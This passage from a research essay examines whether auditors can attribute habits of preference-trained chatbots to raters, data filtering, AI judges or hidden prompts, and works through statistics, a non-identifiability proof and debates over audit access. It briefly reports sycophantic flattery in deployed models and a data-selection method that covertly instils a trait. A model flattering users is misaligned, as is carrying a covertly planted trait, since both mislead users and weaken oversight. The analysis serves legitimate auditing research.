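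Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) showed that selecting the data can have a similar result. Their method, Logit-Linear Selection, picks comparisons from a larger preference dataset so that a model trained on them acquires a chosen trait, even though the comparisons look unrelated to it. A developer's filtering could therefore introduce a trait that the full set of raters' choices would not have taught, so an auditor needs the discarded comparisons as well as those used in training. The result does not show whether human raters pass on hidden traits.

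Retraining can test for a hidden signal of this kind, which reading the comparisons can't rule out. An auditor with the records and the reference model can train one copy on the comparisons and another on the same comparisons with every choice reversed, as the number experiment did, and then question both. If the two copies move in opposite directions on some trait, the choices carry information about it, even if the answers seem to be about something else. The auditor still has to think of asking about that trait. Such a result wouldn't show that the raters had the trait, since their choices may have favoured something that is only correlated with it in that model.

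## What outputs can and cannot establish across the cases

Even with complete annotation records, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a preference that all raters share is a bias, and most evaluators have no such records. The table compares how much investigators established in the main cases, including those where they had evidence beyond a model's text.

| Feature | Baseline | Detection | Location | Attribution |
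|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" and similar words | Human abstracts, Llama Base | Yes | Some stage after pretraining | No; weak evidence from a re-enacted rating task |
| "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin | Human texts, checkpoints for each stage | Yes, in commercial models | Larger rise at DPO, at very low rates | No clear preference in the comparisons |
| Length and jargon | People's choices between matched answers | Yes, in reward models | Not tested for these features | Unclear who or what made the choices |
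| Agreement with the user (Claude 2) | The same question without an opinion | Yes | Partly; some came from earlier stages | Raters' choices favoured agreement, but nobody retrained without that preference |
| Flattery (GPT-4o, April 2025) | The previous version | Yes, within days | One update, by OpenAI's account | Users' clicks may have contributed |
| Confident tone | Answer keys | Yes | Fine-tuning and preference training, in one model family | Raters disliked doubt, but other causes remain |
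| Political opinions | Public surveys | A resemblance that varies with the question format | Disputed | No |
| Toxicity, by raters' gender | A model trained on the other group's ratings | Yes, a small difference | Yes, by design | Yes, by design |
| Dislike of refusals (a reward model) | The same votes with 1,000 reversed | Yes | Reward model only | Yes, in large part |

Investigators could conclude more when the baseline showed what the model should have done, or what it would have done without the suspected influence. With an answer key, they could distinguish a model's confidence from its knowledge, and with a prompt that omitted the user's opinion, they could isolate the effect of that opinion. Comparing a model's answers with survey responses shows only whose answers they resemble. In the two cases where attribution succeeded, researchers controlled the labels and trained a separate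 model on each version.

### How many answers it takes to see a change

Detection is largely a matter of counting. Suppose a word appears in 1% of one model's answers and 2% of another's. The number of answers needed from each model is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the usual 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 answers per model.

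An evaluator who screens 10,000 words at the 5% level should expect about 500 false alarms even if the models are identical. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises z₁ to 4.56 and the number of answers needed to about 8,600. The table gives the same calculation for other changes.

| Change in the share of answers | One feature chosen in advance | Screening 10,000 features |
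|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 87,500 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 8,600 |
| 50% to 53% | 4,400 | 16,200 |
| 50% to 77% | 46 | 170 |

With beta at 0.1, ideal training turns a 53% preference for closing offers of help into a 77% share of answers with offers. An evaluator with the models from before and after training could detect that change from 46 answers each. Distinguishing the 53% preference from an even split in the annotation records would take about 2,200 matched comparisons. The preference can therefore be easier to detect in outputs than in annotations, if training amplified it. With beta at 1, the share rises only to 53%, and the evaluator needs 4,400 answers per model.

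These figures assume independent answers. If an evaluator samples ten answers to each prompt and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.2, the correction for clustered samples multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 2,300 to about 6,400. Sampling one answer to each of 2,300 different prompts avoids this increase.

### Why more answers cannot reveal the reward

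Even if the evaluator collects so many answers that they know the trained model's probabilities exactly, they can't work out which reward produced those probabilities.

Let π(y) be the trained model's probability of writing answer y to some prompt. Choose any beta and any bounded reward r, meaning one whose values stay between two fixed limits. Then construct a reference model with the probabilities

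q(y) = π(y) × exp(−r(y) / beta) / W

where W makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because r is bounded, W is positive and finite, so q is a valid probability distribution. Ideal training of this reference model on r gives

q(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z = π(y) / (W × Z)

The left side and π each sum to 1 over all answers, so W × Z must equal 1. Training therefore produces exactly π(y), the model the evaluator observed, whatever reward we chose. The same construction works for every prompt.

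Requiring r to be bounded excludes very little. A model with a length limit can produce only finitely many answers, so any reward that gives each of them a finite score is bounded.

For example, suppose a model ends 77% of its answers with an offer of help, and beta was 0.1. All three of these histories lead to that model.

| Reference model's share of answers with offers | Raters choose the offer | Trained model's share |
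|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 77% |
| 77% | 50% | 77% |
| 92% | 47% | 77% |

In the last row, the raters disliked the offers, and their choices made the offers rarer. An outsider who blamed the raters for the remaining offers would be wrong about the direction of the raters' influence.

The proof allows any reference model, however unusual. If comparable reference models end 5% of their answers with offers, one that does so 92% of the time is unlikely, which makes the last history less plausible. But that argument relies on information about other models, which the outputs of the model under test do not contain.

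Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, has a similar problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that even perfect knowledge of an agent's optimal behaviour does not fully identify its reward. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities is always one reward that fits, so one can always explain a model's behaviour by supposing that its developer rewarded it for behaving that way.

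The ambiguity is narrower in that setting. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the reward as identifiable up to a term that depends on the agent's situation. These results assume that the agent would choose at random without a reward, which is equivalent to knowing the reference model. An outside evaluator of a language model doesn't know the reference model, so the outputs are consistent with any bounded reward.

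*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* also shows that observing the same agent under two sufficiently different sets of conditions can resolve the ambiguity. A close equivalent for language models would be two versions trained from one reference model on one reward with different betas. Dividing one version's probabilities by the other's would cancel out the reference probabilities, and an evaluator who knew both betas could then use the ratio to calculate the reward differences between answers. Outsiders can seldom count on having such a pair.

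### What the reference model adds

With token probabilities from both the trained model and the real reference model, the evaluator can calculate the reward gap between two answers to the same prompt:

r(A) − r(B) = beta × [ln(π(A) / q(A)) − ln(π(B) / q(B))]

Suppose answers A and B differ only in that A ends with an offer, and the models give them these invented probabilities.

| | Reference model | Trained model | Ratio |
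|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the offer | 0.010% | 0.060% | 6 |
| B, without it | 0.020% | 0.036% | 1.8 |

With beta at 0.1, the gap is 0.1 × ln(6 / 1.8), or 0.12, which corresponds to raters choosing the offer 53% of the time. The evaluator can't recover either answer's absolute reward, but doesn't need to here. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal trained model.

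If beta is unknown, the evaluator can still tell which answer the reward favoured, and whether one feature had a larger effect than another. But the calculation assumes that training reached its optimum and that q is the model preference training started from. An evaluator who uses the base model as q will count the effects of supervised fine-tuning as part of the reward.

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues tested how well one can recover a reward in practice. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained model above toxic outputs from the model before this training. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy.

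That accuracy was slightly higher than the original reward's, which is a drawback for an audit. An auditor wants to recover the original reward's mistakes, and a more accurate reward misses some of them. The researchers also sorted the outputs by toxicity before fitting, which gave the method information about what the reward measured. An auditor looking for an unknown bias can't supply that information. *IR³* (2026) also reconstructs a reward after RLHF, then uses interpretability tools to look for features in it that a model could exploit.

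### One reward, many possible raters

Suppose that an evaluator does recover the 0.12 gap exactly. That corresponds to an overall choice rate of 53%, but many groups of labellers could have produced it. If the developer assigned pairs to labellers at random, any of these would do:

- All raters choose the offer 53% of the time.
- A fifth of the raters choose it 65% of the time, and the rest are indifferent.
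- All raters are indifferent, but an AI judge that always chooses the offer labels 6% of the pairs.
- The raters choose it only 47% of the time, but an AI judge labels half the pairs and chooses it 59% of the time.

Training sees the same mixture of choices in every case, so neither the reward nor the finished model can distinguish them.

Rater identities can separate the first two. If each rater judged 200 matched pairs, chance alone would give their choice rates a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If a fifth of them really chose the offer 65% of the time, the standard deviation would be about 7 points.

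### AI judges that learned from people

The examples with an AI judge are realistic, but according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He estimates that one human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10, while one AI judgment costs less than a cent.

The price difference alone doesn't show that AI judges have replaced people. Lambert also reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that NVIDIA combines human comparisons with AI feedback.

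AI judges sometimes choose differently from people. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) replaced the human votes in 155,577 Arena comparisons with an AI judge's choices, which matched the votes 68% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), which used 300 pairs of answers, human annotators agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, people and AI judges agreed about 80% to 90% of the time, and AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time.

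A 68% match with the votes does not necessarily mean the judge is biased. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so noise in the votes could explain much of the mismatch. The high agreement between AI judges raises more concern about bias, because it fits Lambert's description of AI feedback as consistent but systematically slanted.

An AI judge can also exaggerate a preference it learned from people. Suppose raters choose the answer that ends with an offer 53% of the time, and a judge trained on their choices learns that this answer is usually the safer pick. If the judge then chooses it 90% of the time, the reward gap grows from 0.12 to 2.2. With beta at 1, a model that starts at 50% would end 90% of its answers with an offer, instead of the 53% it would reach from the raters' preference alone.

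Those raters may even have worked for another company, if the developer used a competitor's model as its judge.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI judge's bias as any difference between its preference probabilities and people's. Under this definition, a judge that favors offers exactly as much as people do has no bias. Correcting the judge towards human choices would therefore remove preferences that only the judge has but keep those it shares with raters.

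Even a choice labeled "human" may partly reflect an AI's opinion if the annotator had help from a language model. In one experiment, *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers with annotators who also had help. The help improved the data: notes written by a language model, including the qualities to look for, led to a gain of 1.1 points in the resulting reward model's score. The full procedure, which let annotators consult search engines and leading language models, led to a gain of 3.2 points.

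Human preference datasets also differ in how people made their choices. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) trained models on several of these datasets. Results improved steadily with more data from HelpSteer3, where annotators compared assistants' answers under explicit guidelines. Models trained on SHP did worse than untrained models in every model family. SHP infers preferences from the scores of forum comments, and the users who voted on them had no instructions about what an assistant should do.

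### Instructions, repeated rounds and hidden prompts

Raters' instructions can produce the same outputs as raters' tastes. Lambert describes the instructions that developers and data vendors agree on as intricate documents with many special cases and priorities. An outsider who has the instructions can check whether the model goes beyond them, but few developers publish them.

Instructions and raters can also change between rounds of training. Lambert reports that Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. If each round of ideal training starts from the previous round's model and uses it as the reference, the effects on a feature's log-odds add up:

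total change in log-odds = gap₁ / beta₁ + gap₂ / beta₂ + …

Five rounds with a reward gap of 0.12 and beta at 0.5 therefore have the same effect as a single round with that gap and beta at 0.1. Four more rounds in which raters were indifferent would not change the result. Even someone with both the first reference model and the finished model couldn't tell these histories apart without the checkpoints in between.

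Later raters may also have little opportunity to undo an earlier bias. Developers prefer to have raters compare answers from the current model or its close relatives. Once a model ends 92% of its answers with an offer, only about 15% of randomly drawn pairs contain one answer with an offer and one without. In the other 85%, a rater who dislikes offers can't express that by choosing one answer over the other.

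A hidden system prompt is easier to investigate, because evaluators can repeat the test through an API with their own system prompt and see whether the habit disappears. They should also record the date of each test. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt during the GPT-4o episode before it restored the earlier model, so answers from consecutive days could differ without any new training.

### The dispute over auditors' access

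There has been disagreement over how much access auditors should have. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that queries can show that a problem exists but offer little help in diagnosing it. No auditor can try every possible input, so the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of. Queries alone also can't separate a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. Developers who know the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

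Two other kinds of access go beyond a model's outputs. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal activations. Outside-the-box access covers information about its development, such as training data, methods and internal test results.

White-box access can help an auditor test for sycophancy. No matter how many answers an auditor collects that don't flatter the user's politics, other queries might still produce answers that do. If a classifier can't tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

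White-box access wouldn't reveal who rated the answers. In Casper and colleagues' classification, an auditor who has the weights still needs outside-the-box access to examine training data and methods. The method in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* needs both kinds of access because it estimates the feedback signal from a tuned model's activations and compares the estimate with the real feedback.

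Casper and colleagues add that knowing a model's training relied on an unrepresentative group of people can suggest which social biases to look for. The experiments with known raters support treating this only as a lead, because models trained on choices from Chile and Mexico still gave survey answers closer to those of Americans and Britons.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should at least be able to test a system by querying it, mainly because the resulting evidence is clearly about the system itself. A biased answer is an observation of the model's behaviour, whereas an auditor who finds a biased comparison in the training data still has to show that it affected the model. Query tests also expose no trade secrets, cost less, and keep working when the developer changes its training methods.

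Output-based tests also suit independent auditors. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the company hires, from third parties it does not hire, such as journalists and non-profit groups. A third party can query a public product without asking the company for access to its files. The company could still close the third party's account or threaten legal action, so the independence is incomplete.

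Cen and Alur accept that query tests cannot show some things, including what developers intended and whether they followed good practice. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles and emphasis suggest. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, which is reasonable for checking whether a hiring tool treats groups equally, but a claim about raters requires information about that process.

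They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that raters were indifferent to offers of help, with the reference model unknown. By the proof above, any outputs that could result from training with biased raters could also result from training with indifferent raters and some reference model. Therefore, if a test wrongly flags indifferent raters as biased at most 5% of the time, it will also flag biased raters at most 5% of the time.

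Developers worry that broader access could leak trade secrets, and annotation records may also contain private information about workers. Casper and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including secure rooms on the developer's premises and confidentiality agreements. In another arrangement they describe, auditors write their tests using a mock model and dataset, and the developer runs them on the real ones. An auditor could count how often each rater preferred answers with offers without seeing any rater's name.

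### What developers disclose about raters

Public information about raters has become scarcer. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to examine the published documentation of six model series (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). Developers usually described the form of the annotation task, such as a choice between two answers, but gave limited information about how they selected and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites this survey for the finding that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

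A broader survey also found little openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024. The averages are not strictly comparable because the indicators and the set of companies changed, but most companies that appeared in both years scored lower. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the most opaque topics.

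Several indicators would help with attribution. They ask for:

- the five largest sources of new human-generated data
- the instructions for producing that data
- the workers' pay, location and labour protections
- the five largest sources of synthetic data, and its purpose
- the use of customers' data in training
- the system prompt

A company that disclosed all of this would let an evaluator rule out some explanations. For example, several companies stated for the 2024 index that they used no human labour to create training data, so their own paid raters could not have caused a bias. But the questions about workers do not cover age, education or politics, the traits that evaluators try to infer from survey answers. A company could also answer every question without releasing any comparisons.

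The laws that Cen and Alur summarized in 2024 mostly concern the effects of finished systems and the handling of personal data. The EU's AI Act provides for assessments of high-risk systems, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers special access to platforms' data. Cen and Alur describe no law that requires a developer to say who compared a chatbot's answers. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI were slightly more transparent, but mostly about matters such as usage policies.

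Contracts may prevent some developers from publishing their comparisons. Lambert reports that vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from releasing what they make with the data. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released all the human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.
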